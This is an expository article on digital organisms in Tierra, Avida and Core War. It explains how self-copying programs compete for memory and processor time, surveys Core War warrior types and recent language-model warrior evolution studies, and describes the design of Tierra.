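# Digital organisms competing for processor time in Tierra, Avida and Core War

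## Self-copying programs and the resources they compete for

A digital organism is a program that copies itself inside a virtual computer, which is a computer simulated in software. Copying occasionally introduces errors, which the program's descendants inherit. These programs run only in the virtual computer, and the real machine handles them as data. Researchers have used digital organisms to study evolution since about 1990. The two best-known systems are Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built, and Avida, which a group at the California Institute of Technology began a few years later. Both came after Core War, a 1984 game in which people write short programs that try to disable one another inside a shared memory.

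Programs in all three systems need memory and processor time, both of which are scarce. Processor time is the share of the computer's instruction executions that a program receives (many papers call it CPU time). AI systems that can start more copies of themselves would face the same shortage, since every copy needs computing power.

### How one processor runs many programs

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells. A cell's number is its address, and each cell holds another number, which the processor can treat as data or as an instruction. Each machine instruction is a small step, such as copying the contents of one cell into another, adding one to a number, or jumping to a different address. A marker called the instruction pointer holds the address of the next instruction. The processor fetches that instruction, identifies it, carries it out, moves the pointer forward one cell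 and starts again. A jump sends the pointer elsewhere in memory, and a backward jump makes a loop.

A program is itself a stretch of filled cells, so an instruction that copies cells can copy the program it belongs to without any special mechanism.

A processor carries out one instruction at a time, so it runs many programs by switching among them. It keeps a separate instruction pointer for each program, executes a few instructions of one, notes where it stopped and moves to the next. If the turns are short compared with the time a program needs to copy itself, the programs behave almost as if they ran side by side, as *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) points out about Tierra. But adding programs does not increase the total number of instructions the processor can execute in a given time. Ray's larger machines executed about a million of Tierra's instructions a minute. Ten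 programs with equal turns would get 100,000 each, and an eleventh would reduce each program's share to about 91,000. A system's rule for dividing processor time among its programs is called its allocation rule, and it does not have to give them equal turns.

### How a program copies itself

In ordinary words, a self-copying program can be as short as this:

1. Find the first and last cells of this program and work out its length.
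2. Reserve a free stretch of memory of that length.
3. Copy the next instruction into the new stretch.
4. If any instruction remains to copy, go back to line 3.
5. Give the new copy an instruction pointer of its own, then go back to line 2.

Ray's first organism, which he called the ancestor, follows this plan in 80 instructions. It executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 for each later one, because it measures itself only once. This is about ten instructions executed for each instruction copied. Most of them are executed in the loop on lines 3 and 4, so a shorter program generally copies itself sooner. Line 5 is just as important, because a copy does nothing until it has an instruction pointer and the system starts giving it turns.

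### From copying to natural selection

Self-copying programs soon run out of space. Tierra's organisms live in a shared memory, which Ray called the soup, that usually had 60,000 cells. Starting from a single ancestor, the population reached about 375 after roughly 400,000 executed instructions, and the soup was then 80 percent full. Tierra starts deleting organisms at that level because the system would soon lock up if none were removed. From then on, each newborn occupies space that an earlier organism has lost.

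Processor time sets a second limit, on the number of births. At 813 instructions a copy, a million executed instructions allow at most 1,230 births, however many organisms share them. If a copying error produces a variant that needs only 700 instructions, and every organism receives equal time, the variant doubles eight times while the original type doubles seven times. If the two types started equal in number, the variant now outnumbers the original two to one, and deletions that affect both types at the same rate don't change that ratio. In a full memory, the slower type eventually disappears, even if the faster type never attacks it.

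"Competition" means no more than this here: what one program receives, another does not. The programs need no aims for it to happen.

The example meets all the conditions that natural selection requires. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*, a study that used Avida, lists them as replication, heritable variation and differential fitness. That is, things copy themselves, the copies differ in ways that they pass on, and some of those differences affect how many copies follow. According to the study, differential fitness results from competition for memory space and processor time.

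This is also why people in the field tend to dislike the word "simulation". *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) calls Avida an instantiation of Darwinian evolution. Ray contrasted digital organisms with the evolutionary programs of his day, in which the simulator scored each candidate by a criterion the programmer had written and then copied the survivors. A digital organism copies itself, and its number of offspring depends on what happens when the processor executes its code. The distinction is fair, but it can make these worlds sound more natural than they are, because people still choose the memory size, instruction set, error rate and allocation rule.

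### Copying without evolving

Ray regarded a system as living if it copied itself and was capable of open-ended evolution. The Core War programs, computer viruses and worms of his day met only half of that definition, he wrote in 1991: they could replicate, "but fortunately, not" evolve. (A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself; a virus spreads by inserting itself into other software.)

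Programs can copy themselves and compete for space without evolving. *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats*, a 1985 article by A. K. Dewdney, gives an example from a reader. Dewdney was the *Scientific American* columnist who had introduced Core War the year before. Employees at one company were fond of a guessing game called Animal, and a programmer who wanted everyone to have the same version made the game copy itself into another user's directory each time someone played. Eventually every directory in the company's system held a copy, and the copies began to clog the disks. A new version solved the problem by copying itself twice per game, overwriting the old copies, and deleting itself after a year. The population had grown, filled its space and given way to a faster-copying type, but it had not evolved in the sense that matters for digital organisms, because a person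 wrote the new version and the original could only produce identical copies of itself.

Ray argued that ordinary machine languages are too brittle for random copying errors to be useful. Virtually none of the programs one could write in them work, so a random change almost certainly breaks the program. He illustrated this with Redcode, the language of Core War. It appears to have about ten instructions, but most of them carry numbers and addressing options, and counting every combination brings the total to about 100 billion. He gave Tierra's language 32 instructions, with no numbers attached, so that a random change would more often turn one usable instruction into another.

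Two earlier attempts support his view. Frederick Stahl, another of Dewdney's correspondents, had built a small world on an IBM 650 after reading a June 1959 article on self-reproducing mechanisms. His creatures crawled through a strip of memory, ate any nonzero cell, and copied themselves with occasional random changes once they had eaten enough. A supervising program divided execution time among the living creatures. Stahl's world thus had copying, inherited variation and rationed processor time three decades before Tierra. He gave up after one production run, in which a sterile mutant ate the only fertile creature, and concluded that interesting results would require far larger memories and longer runs.

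Steen Rasmussen, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tried again in 1989 with self-copying programs in Redcode. Adami writes in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* that these programs inevitably overwrote their neighbours while trying to copy themselves, and the populations died out very quickly. In *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) attribute the failure more to the language, in which mutations produced many unstable organisms. The two explanations are compatible, and Ray addressed both problems by changing the language and barring organisms from writing into memory that belonged to others.

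So Ray's claim holds for the viruses and contest programs of the time, but Stahl and Rasmussen had tried mutation before him. In their worlds, too few of the mutants, and too few of their neighbours, survived. The proportion needed can be small. Adami and Brown reported in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* that more than 90 percent of mutations in an early version of Avida, whose designers had Tierra's example to work from, still produced programs that could not sustain themselves. The remaining mutations were enough for evolution to proceed.

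### From Darwin to Avida

Self-reproducing software is nearly as old as the digital computer. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, dates the first examples to the 1940s and especially the 1950s. Core War descends from Darwin, a game that a programmer named Vyssotsky proposed at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey in August 1961. In Darwin, programs would reproduce inside a computer's memory and kill the programs of other players. That same night, his colleague McIlroy wrote the umpire, the program that supervised the game. The flyer with the rules advertised "survival and (hopefully) evolution".

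The programs evolved mainly through the players' revisions. Bell Labs' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971), a journal letter with the original rules attached, explains that after each game players could study one another's programs and rewrite their own for the next. Copying was awkward because a program that moved to new addresses had to correct its internal references, and Vyssotsky's five-instruction loop for doing this became standard at once. Within a couple of weeks a third colleague, Morris, wrote a program so effective that it ended the game. Each of his organisms adjusted its method of attack according to what had worked and passed a successful setting to its offspring. This was a narrow form of inherited variation, although Morris had designed the one number that could vary.

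Core War followed in May 1984, when Dewdney described it in his column. Several hundred readers sent for the guidelines, and the game spread among hobbyists. Tierra came next, and *How I created life in a virtual universe* (Ray, 1993) dates its first free run to the night of January 3, 1990. Ray published his full account of the system in 1991.

Accounts differ on where the idea came from. Adami, like Fortuna and colleagues, traces the field to the computer viruses of the 1980s. Ray traced his own part in it to a chance conversation at a Go club about ten years before he bought his first computer. He was then a graduate student studying tropical vines. He asked a player to explain the game, and the player mentioned that one could write a program that copied itself. Ray recalled that he later searched for similar work and found none. Yet he also said that when he met Rasmussen in October 1989,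 three months before Tierra ran, Rasmussen was already experimenting with a soup of machine instructions. As Ray saw it, Rasmussen hoped that self-copying would arise spontaneously, while Ray meant to start with a program that could already copy itself and see what it became.

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. In *Digital Evolution*, a magazine-style profile of his work, Adami described Tierra as "a proof of concept". He wanted a system in which researchers could run experiments as biologists do with the bacterium *E. coli*. In the early days, the team would leave the program running overnight and find in the morning that an error in the code had led evolution down a strange path.

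### What a copy gains

Tierra, Avida and Core War each need a rule for dividing processor time among programs. These rules differ more than one might expect, and they determine what a program gains by copying itself.

In Darwin, a program kept control of the processor until it probed a protected cell of another program, which then took control. An extra copy therefore brought no processor time of its own, but it added protected cells that an opponent might probe by mistake.

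In 1985, Dewdney let each Core War player have several programs running at once, which raised the question of how to divide processor time. Suppose one player has three programs and the other has two. If every program gets one turn per round, the first player receives three fifths of the processor time, and a fourth program would raise that to two thirds. If the players alternate instead, each receives half, however many programs they have, and an extra program only leaves fewer turns for its owner's other programs. Dewdney chose alternation because he thought that giving every program a turn would put too much weight on "unlimited proliferation". Copies could still be useful under his rule, for instance as spares from which a damaged program might repair itself.

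Tierra gives every newborn a place in the queue for turns, so a lineage gets more processor time as it multiplies. The size of the increase depends on how common the lineage already is. With equal turns, a lineage that has *a* of the *N* programs in memory receives *a*/*N* of the time, and one more copy raises this to (*a* + 1)/(*N* + 1). The first copy of a single mutant among 375 organisms almost doubles the lineage's share, while another copy in a lineage that already fills nearly the whole memory adds almost nothing, and the processor time it receives comes mostly from its own relatives.

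Avida also gives newborns turns, but it lengthens the turns of organisms that perform computations the experimenter has chosen to reward. Adami and Brown held the average turn constant, so a bonus for some organisms shortens the turns of the rest. A copy that inherits the rewarded code starts with at least an average supply of processor time. Once the code has spread through the population, a copy without it gets too little processor time to compete.

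## Core War: contests between programs

Core War is the oldest of the three systems, and the only one in which people write every program. Players call the programs warriors and write them in Redcode. A supervising program called MARS (Memory Array Redcode Simulator) loads two warriors into the memory of a virtual computer and executes one instruction from each in turn. A warrior loses when it reaches an instruction that MARS cannot execute. Under the 1984 rules, MARS placed the warriors at random, at least 1,000 memory cells apart, and a contest still running at its time limit was a draw.

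The memory is a ring, so the last cell is next to the first. The original game had 8,000 cells, and Ilmari Karonen writes that this is still the most popular size in a beginners' guide to the 1994 draft standard, which players adopted. Every address in Redcode is a distance from the instruction that contains it, so 0 means the instruction's own cell, 1 the next cell and −1 the previous one. The language does not give a warrior its own position in the ring or its opponent's.

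Each cell holds one instruction, which consists of a short name and up to two numbers. MARS does not distinguish between code and data. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its own, and MARS will try to execute whatever is in the cell that the instruction pointer indicates. One instruction, DAT, exists only to hold data, and executing it is fatal. In the later standard, empty memory is filled with DATs, so a warrior can lose by running past its own last instruction.

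### A program one instruction long

The simplest warrior, Imp, is `MOV 0, 1`. MOV copies the contents of one cell into another. Here the source is address 0, the cell that holds the MOV itself, and the destination is address 1, the cell after it. If Imp starts in cell 100, its turns go like this:

| Imp's turn | MARS executes | Effect | Pointer moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 100 | copies `MOV 0, 1` into cell 101 | cell 101 |
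| 2 | cell 101 | copies `MOV 0, 1` into cell 102 | cell 102 |
| 3 | cell 102 | copies `MOV 0, 1` into cell 103 | cell 103 |
| 8,000 | cell 99 | copies `MOV 0, 1` into cell 100 | cell 100 |

Imp makes a copy of itself every turn, but only one copy is ever active, because there is only one instruction pointer.

Imp is hard to hit because it occupies one cell and keeps moving. It ties often, as *My First Corewar Book* notes, but seldom wins. When it runs over another warrior, it leaves a trail of `MOV 0, 1` instructions, which MARS can execute. Sooner or later the other warrior's pointer jumps back into the overwritten stretch, and that warrior becomes a second Imp following the first around the ring. Both keep running until time runs out. *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory*, Dewdney's Core War column of January 1987, gives a two-instruction defence. One instruction writes a zero,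 which MARS cannot execute, into the cell just before the defence, and the other jumps back to repeat it. An Imp can only arrive from that side, so the zero erases it.

### More processes, same number of turns

In 1985 Dewdney added the instruction SPL ("split"), which gives a warrior another instruction pointer. Each pointer runs a separate process, and a warrior loses only when all its processes have ended. The later standard kept his rule of alternating between players. According to Karonen, MARS holds each warrior's processes in a queue and executes one instruction from each warrior in turn, however long the queues are. If warrior A has three processes and warrior B has one, the order is A1, B1, A2, B1, A3, B1, and then A1 again.

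With *n* processes, each one therefore gets 1/*n* of its warrior's turns, or 1/(2*n*) of the processor time in a two-warrior contest. Each of a thousand Imps belonging to one warrior moves a thousand times more slowly than a single Imp would. Dewdney worked out that a warrior launching a stream of Imps needs *n* turns to move *n* Imps forward by one cell. In that time only one Imp can reach the cell the opponent is defending, and the opponent needs to execute its defence only once to erase it.

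Copying makes a warrior harder to kill. If a bomb ends one of a warrior's fifty processes, the other forty-nine share the lost process's turns, so the warrior loses no processor time.

MICE, a program with this sort of resilience, won the first international tournament, held in Boston late in 1986 with 31 entries. It is eight instructions long. It writes a copy of itself about 833 cells further on, starts the copy with an SPL, and begins again, and every copy does the same. Each copy also checks whether its own first cell still contains a zero. If something has overwritten that cell, the copy runs into a DAT and ends, which prevents it from turning into an enemy Imp. In the final round MICE met CHANG1, a warrior that scattered zeros through memory and launched many Imps. CHANG1 destroyed some of the copies. In one battle a copy of MICE landed on CHANG1's main program and destroyed it, but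 enough Imps were already running to survive until time ran out. All four battles were draws. MICE took the title by beating the third finalist, another entry by its programmer.

### Bombers, replicators and scanners

MICE is a replicator, one of three broad types of warrior. Another type is the bomber, and the standard example is Dwarf, a four-cell program that is also one of Dewdney's early programs. In the version Karonen explains, Dwarf adds 4 to a stored address, copies a DAT to that address, and jumps back to the start. It drops one bomb every three turns, on every fourth cell, and takes 6,000 turns to go once around a ring of 8,000 cells. Because 8,000 is divisible by 4, the bombs come back to Dwarf's data cell and miss its code. Dwarf will hit any stationary program of four or more cells before it completes the circuit.

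A scanner probes memory until it finds something before attacking. It usually attacks first with the instruction `SPL 0`. An opposing process that executes this creates another process at the same cell, which executes it again, so the opponent soon has a great many processes that only produce more processes. The attack depends completely on the allocation rule, which gives the opponent a fixed supply of turns however many processes it has. Its useful code therefore almost stops running. If 10 processes out of 1,000 are doing useful work, they get 1 percent of the turns. The scanner can then fill memory with DATs to end the opponent's processes.

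Players compare the three types to stone (bombers), paper (replicators) and scissors (scanners), because each tends to beat one of the others and lose to the third. According to *My First Corewar Book*, replicators survive bombers by making copies faster than the bombs can destroy them. Bombers beat scanners because scanners are longer programs and easier to hit. Scanners beat replicators by stalling the many working processes that make them strong. A good idea can overturn these tendencies. The same book credits a player named Mintardjo with a bomber that could deal with replicators, after he added a routine that sweeps through the whole memory twice.

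A circle like this, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is called cyclic dominance. It means there may be no best warrior, only a best warrior for a given set of opponents. A long series of victories also need not add up to progress. A bomber can replace a scanner as champion, a replicator can replace the bomber, and a new scanner can replace the replicator, so that a scanner is champion again.

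### Breeding warriors with a language model

People have also tried to evolve warriors automatically, usually by genetic programming, in which a computer varies programs at random, runs contests among them and builds the next generation from the best. A system called μGP, by Corno, Sánchez and Squillero, produced some of the top warriors for very small memories. But *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reports that most such methods did not scale up to the full game. A likely reason is the brittleness that Ray complained of.

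Kumar and colleagues, at MIT and Sakana AI, replaced random changes with a language model. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. They gave it a short Redcode manual and an existing warrior, and told it to modify the warrior in ways that might improve it. The model received no results from earlier battles. The simulator selected which of its proposals to keep.

The project takes its name from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Biologists use her for the hypothesis that species must keep adapting just to hold their own against other species that are adapting too. A run starts from one warrior, *w*₀. In each round *t*, the system searches for a new warrior that does as well as possible in battles against all its predecessors together:

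*w*ₜ = argmax over *w* of E[Fitness(*w*; {*w*₀, …, *w*ₜ₋₁})]

E is the average over 20 battles for each candidate, with random starting positions. Earlier warriors do not change. A warrior gains fitness by surviving and by eliminating others. In a battle of *N* warriors that lasts *T* steps, the warriors still running at each step share *N*/*T* points equally. If one of two warriors stops running halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. If both last to the end, each gets 1.

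The system searches for strong warriors with a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into a grid by the number of processes they start and the amount of memory they touch. Each square keeps only the best warrior of its kind. The search repeatedly picks a warrior from the grid at random, has the language model modify it, runs the battles, and places the result in the square that matches its behaviour if that square is empty or its occupant scored lower. A poor warrior that works in an unusual way can therefore survive long enough to lead to a good one. A search that always modifies the best warrior found so far tends to get stuck, because the route to a strong program often leads through weak ones. When Kumar and colleagues collapsed the grid into a single square, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

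#### Specialists against human warriors

The first experiment had only one round per run. For each of 294 warriors written by people, the system ran a 1,000-step search for a warrior that would beat it. Together, the resulting specialists beat 89.1 percent of the human warriors and beat or tied 283 of them (96.3 percent). A warrior that the language model wrote in a single attempt beat 1.7 percent on average, and the warriors from a set of eight attempts together beat 22.1 percent.

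The 96.3 percent is easy to misread because it counts every human warrior that at least one specialist beat or tied, and the search had aimed a specialist at each of them. A single specialist beat or tied only 27.9 percent of the human warriors on average. This gap is consistent with cyclic dominance, in which almost any warrior can be beaten, but seldom by the same program that beats another. The comparison with unaided attempts also needs some care, since it sets eight samples against 294 searches of 1,000 steps each.

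#### Generality and convergence over many rounds

For the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran many rounds starting from each of 96 human warriors. They measured a new warrior's generality as the share of 317 human warriors it beat or tied without having trained against them. Generality rose over the rounds, and one of the strongest new warriors beat 80 percent of the human warriors.

They also looked at whether separate runs produced similar warriors. They described a warrior's behaviour by its scores against each of the human-written opponents, and its code by an embedding, a list of numbers that a second language model computes from the text. Over the rounds, warriors from different runs became more alike in behaviour, while their code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated animals evolve similar traits, such as eyes,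 by different genetic routes.

The convergence is weak. It appears only in statistics over many runs, and some individual runs don't show it. It also slows down. The measurements fit a logarithmic curve, so matching the convergence of the first ten rounds would take until round 100, and matching it again would take until round 1,000. The method itself causes some of the settling down within a single run, because the newest champion is one of two opponents in round 2 but one of ten in round 10, so the task changes less each time. That cannot explain why different runs grew alike, which the paper attributes to a general-purpose way of playing that attracts them all. But every run used the same language model and prompts, which may account for some of the similarity.

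Kumar and colleagues measured cycling by counting sets of three warriors in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. The number of such sets fell by 77 percent when each new warrior faced the last ten champions instead of only the most recent. A warrior that has to beat only the latest champion can do so with a type that lost three rounds ago, whereas one that faces every past champion has to cope with all the types at once.

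The strongest warriors, on average, started many processes and touched little memory. Extra processes bring no extra turns in Core War, so the paper attributes their advantage to the fact that an opponent has to end every process, which is also why MICE was successful. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread over more of the memory did better.

### How rank depends on the opponents

Another set of contests suggests that a rank in Core War means little by itself. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs for six competitive games, including Core War, and revise them after each round with access to logs of previous battles. In one part, the models competed against each other. In another, they tried to climb a ladder of 264 warriors written by humans and ranked by strength, but none reached the top. A model played seven rounds against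 each warrior, revising its own code between rounds, and moved up if it won both a majority of the rounds and the last one.

| Model | Core War rating against other models | Highest human warrior beaten, of 264 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 1199 | 201 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 |

The two orders are almost reversed. GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models in the study but came within four places of the top of the ladder. This could be partly luck, since there are only four models to compare and the ladder figures come from the best of five runs. The tasks also differ, because opponents on the ladder never change, while those in the head-to-head contests were revising their code too. A model on the ladder can therefore look for a way to counter one opponent over several rounds, much as each specialist in *Digital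 Red Queen* countered a single warrior.

Adding players also made the outcome less stable. The winner changed from one round to the next 18.2 percent of the time in contests between two models, and 48.4 percent of the time in contests among six. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may well complete the ladder, so the results are better evidence about contests than about the limits of language models.

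### What a contest leaves out

In all these studies, someone decides in advance what counts as winning and what happens to the winner. Several results of the contests depend on these decisions, which no one makes for a population that reproduces freely.

*Digital Red Queen* keeps its old champions on the list of opponents permanently, and the pressure from them reduced the cycles. In a shared memory, a type that dies out stops exerting pressure, and a defence against it becomes a useless burden. The grid also gives weak but unusual warriors a protected place, which they would not have if they competed for space. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces a single line of descent and suggest letting many warriors evolve together as a next step.

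Contests also don't measure how much fighting would slow a program's reproduction. A warrior that spends half its turns bombing loses nothing if the bombs end the battle. In a population that lives by copying, the same program would reproduce at about half the speed and any neighbour could take the space it cleared, so attacks that win tournaments could be a poor way to leave descendants.

Core War counts coexistence as a draw. If two programs could live side by side indefinitely, or if one depended on the other, they would get the same score as two Imps chasing each other around the ring. Contests also reveal cyclic dominance, in which bombers beat scanners, scanners beat replicators and replicators beat bombers, but not whether a mixed population would keep all three types, swing from one to the next, or lose one by chance. That depends on how fast each type reproduces, how programs die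 and where their offspring go, which a contest does not specify.

### Coreworld, or Redcode without a winner

Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues kept Redcode but removed the contest in a simulator they described in *Core-Evolution* (1989). They named it VENUS, in reply to MARS, because they wanted programs to create something instead of killing each other. The system became known as Coreworld, after the title of their 1990 paper.

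Its memory was a ring of 3,584 cells. It allocated processor time to cells, which neither Core War nor Tierra did. At every update, each cell accumulated a fraction of the processor time needed to execute one instruction, up to a ceiling. The simulator executed an instruction only if the cells within a certain distance together held enough for one whole execution, which then used up that amount. Instruction pointers that crowded together therefore slowed one another down. Rasmussen and colleagues called a world with a generous supply of processor time a jungle and one with a meagre supply a desert. Two kinds of noise kept the system changing. A MOV sometimes changed the instruction it copied into a random one, and new instruction pointers occasionally appeared at random places. At most 220 pointers could be active at a time.

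The programs people had written, both the group's own designs and those built for Core War, all died out after a number of generations. The group started many of the runs with an eight-instruction self-copier, which first filled the memory with copies. Then more and more of the copies broke. Some of the broken copies kept running as loops that copied one instruction over and over, and in one run a single type of instruction came to occupy 2,859 of the 3,584 cells.

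In rich worlds where instructions could reach far enough, large areas sometimes turned into a lasting mixture of MOVs and SPLs that nobody had designed. The MOVs mostly copied other MOVs and SPLs, and the SPLs supplied them with instruction pointers. No particular instruction was essential, so a copying error did no harm. In one run, two such structures developed after about 18 million executed instructions, and MOVs and SPLs then filled more than a third of the memory. The mixture spread and absorbed or altered whatever it touched, but it did not make true copies of itself. Programs in a one-dimensional world cannot get past each other, and those that meet mix their instructions, which Rasmussen and colleagues compared to sex.

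To compare these structures, they multiplied three quantities: the number of instructions that interact, the number of different kinds of instruction minus one, and the fraction of possible disturbances that leave the structure working. Imp scores zero because it has only one kind of instruction. The eight-instruction self-copier scores close to zero because changing any one of its instructions, or letting a stray pointer into it, stops it from replicating. The MOV and SPL mixture scores high. They admitted that the measure is crude, and they applied it to structures they had already singled out as interesting, but it does reflect that their world selected for robustness more than for accurate copying.

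Adami's summary, that the programs overwrote their neighbours and the populations quickly died, is therefore correct for the self-copiers but incomplete for Coreworld as a whole. Something persisted there, but it had lost the faithful copying that natural selection needs to accumulate improvements. Rasmussen and colleagues saw nothing new appear after the original self-copiers, the one-instruction loops and the stable mixtures, and they declined to call the process open-ended evolution. In other runs MOV nearly disappeared, which removed most of the copying and most of the mutation, and activity in the memory almost stopped.

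A self-copying program in Coreworld could fail because of its own copying error, a stray pointer, or a neighbour's MOV instruction overwriting its code, and the experiments don't distinguish between these causes. Tierra eliminated the third by preventing organisms from writing to each other's memory.

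## How Tierra divides memory and processor time

Ray designed Tierra's organisms together with the virtual computer they run on. The computer has a shared memory, a small operating system that allocates memory and processor time, and a separate processor for each organism. Each processor has four registers (slots that hold one number each), a stack that holds up to ten numbers, an error flag, and an instruction pointer.

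### Why Ray used a virtual computer

In 1991, Ray gave three reasons for keeping digital organisms out of the machine code of real computers, and he considered safety the most urgent. If self-copying programs could evolve on real machines, they might become viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. Ray thought that programs inside a virtual computer were no more dangerous than a word processor's text file.

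His second reason was portability. Organisms written for one make of processor would become obsolete along with it, while a virtual computer can move to new hardware. The third was the brittleness of ordinary machine languages. Ray remarked that, since code that cannot evolve poses no evolutionary threat, this brittleness might make the other two reasons moot.

But Ray was building a language that would tolerate random changes, so the safety argument mattered specifically for his own organisms. They are confined because a simulated processor can carry out only the instructions on a fixed list, and none on the original list reaches anything outside Tierra's memory. The program's manual, *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (Ray, 1998), lists the absence of input and output as one of the original design's shortcomings. The confinement therefore depends on the simulator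 working correctly, not on the organisms' code.

### Thirty-two instructions and no numbers

Each Tierran instruction is five bits long, and Ray gave all 32 possible patterns a meaning, so flipping a bit always turns one valid instruction into another. When a processor cannot carry out an instruction, it sets its error flag and goes on to the next one. A mutant can therefore contain several useless instructions and keep running. Ray based the size of the instruction set on the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter words stand for 20 amino acids.

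Tierra's instructions contain no numbers, so a program has to construct any number it needs. Ray's ancestor, the 80-instruction program that starts each run, needs the number 4 early on. It sets a register to zero, flips the lowest bit to get 1, and shifts the bits left twice to get 2 and then 4. This takes four instructions, whereas an ordinary program would include the 4 directly in an instruction.

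Leaving out numbers also rules out ordinary jumps, which specify the address to jump to. Ray borrowed his solution from molecular biology, where molecules find each other by matching shapes. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when executed and serve as markers. If these are written as 0 and 1, a jump followed by `0 0 0 1` makes the processor search outward in both directions for the nearest `1 1 1 0`, the same pattern with every digit reversed. The processor then continues from the end of that pattern. If the search fails, it sets the error flag and ignores the jump.

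Ray usually limited the search for a pattern to between 200 and 400 instructions. The search does not stop at an organism's boundary, and the ancestor is only 80 instructions long, so even the shorter limit reaches well into its neighbours. A program that lacks the pattern may find it in another program.

Small mutations in these markers can also have large effects. A marker has five bits, so a single-bit flip can change it in five ways. One flip turns a 0 marker into a 1 marker or the reverse, which leaves a valid pattern that may match a different place. The other four turn the marker into an active instruction, which breaks or shortens the pattern.

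Ray had little evidence about which of these choices mattered. In *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (1995), he admitted he had no data to support his suspicion about large instruction sets. He had first tested a single language, and its organisms evolved, which showed that the language was good enough but not why. In 1992 he added three more languages after a series of meetings at the Santa Fe Institute. The four languages differed in how well their organisms evolved, but he still could not say which features were responsible.

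### Private writing, public reading

An organism can write only to its own block of memory and to one other block, which it may reserve for an offspring. Ray introduced this restriction to stop organisms from overwriting one another, and he compared it to a cell membrane.

He called the membrane "semi-permeable" because organisms can still read and execute each other's code. An organism's instruction pointer can enter a neighbour's block, run a routine there and return. This uses the visitor's processor time, and the neighbour loses neither code nor turns. The neighbour may still suffer, because the visitor can use the routine to produce offspring that compete with the neighbour's. The parasites that evolved in Tierra reproduced this way.

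### One reproduction, instruction by instruction

Ray wrote the ancestor while debugging the simulator and gave it no ability except copying itself. He published an annotated listing in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (Ray). If its 80 cells are numbered from 0 to 79, one reproduction goes as follows:

1. In cells 0 to 22, the ancestor searches backward for the pattern that marks its beginning and forward for the one that marks its end. It subtracts one address from the other and gets its length, 80.
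2. In cell 27, it reserves a free block of 80 cells.
3. In cell 28, it calls its copying routine, which starts at cell 40.
4. In cells 51 to 65, it copies one instruction into the new block, subtracts one from the number still to copy, checks whether any remain, moves both addresses forward by one and jumps back to copy the next.
5. In cell 33, once the copying has finished, it executes the instruction DIVIDE. The offspring receives its own processor, with an instruction pointer, and the mother can no longer write in its block.
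6. In cell 34, it jumps back to step 2.

The listing accounts for every instruction that the ancestor executes:

| Part of the reproduction | First copy | Later copies |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring itself | 27 | 0 |
| Reserving memory and entering the copying routine | 9 | 9 |
| Copying 80 instructions | 794 | 794 |
| Leaving the routine and dividing | 9 | 9 |
| Jumping back to start again | 0 | 1 |
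| Total | 839 | 813 |

The 794 instructions come from 79 passes through the loop at ten each, plus a last pass that exits after four. Four of the ten are markers for the exit jump, and the pointer runs over them whenever the jump is not needed. Markers make up 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions. This leaves considerable room for improvement, and Ray later called his design "not a particularly clever one".

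A program of length *L* with the same routine executes 10*L* + 13 instructions to make each copy after the first. Unless the program is very short, the 10*L* term accounts for nearly all of them.

### The slicer and the filling of the soup

A part of the operating system called the slicer hands out processor time. It keeps the organisms in a circular queue and lets each execute a certain number of instructions, called its slice, before moving to the next. A newborn enters the queue directly ahead of its mother. The mother is taking her turn at that moment, so every other organism gets a slice before the newborn does.

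At the start of a run, the population roughly doubles each time every organism has executed a little over 800 instructions, so it reaches about 375 between the eighth and ninth doublings. By then the organisms have executed about 400,000 instructions. Just over 300,000 of these went into completed copies, and most of the rest went into unfinished offspring.

Tierra begins deleting organisms when 80 percent of the soup, or 48,000 cells, is in use. That is enough room for 600 programs of the ancestor's length, but the population stops growing near 375 because organisms also hold blocks in which they are still building offspring.

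### The reaper

A program that copies itself forever is an endless loop, and a computer's memory does not wear out, so nothing in the soup would die unless the designer arranged it. Designers of similar systems arranged death in different ways. According to Ray, Barton-Davis made an organism's processor more error-prone as it aged, and Gray let each program attempt reproduction six times before it died.

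Tierra uses a second queue, which Ray called the reaper. Newborns join at the bottom. When the soup reaches its limit, Tierra removes organisms from the top of the queue until enough memory is free. An organism that causes an error moves up one place, unless the one above it has made more errors. An organism moves down one place when it successfully executes either of two instructions that are hard to execute without an error, unless it has made more errors than the one below it. Badly broken programs therefore rise quickly and die young, but the others also rise as they age.

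A removed organism loses its memory rights and its places in both queues. Its code stays in the soup until another organism receives the space and writes over it. Until then, other organisms can still execute the code if their instruction pointers reach it.

Soon after the soup fills, most organisms reproduce only once before the reaper removes them. This is roughly what we would expect, since a population of constant size has one death for every birth. The reaper does not select organisms by length or number of offspring.

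### Where the variation comes from

Tierra introduces errors by flipping bits at two main rates. It flips a randomly chosen bit in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions that the organisms execute in total. Ray compared these flips to mutations caused by cosmic rays. They prevent any organism from living forever, because its code eventually stops working. Tierra also flips a bit during copying, about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

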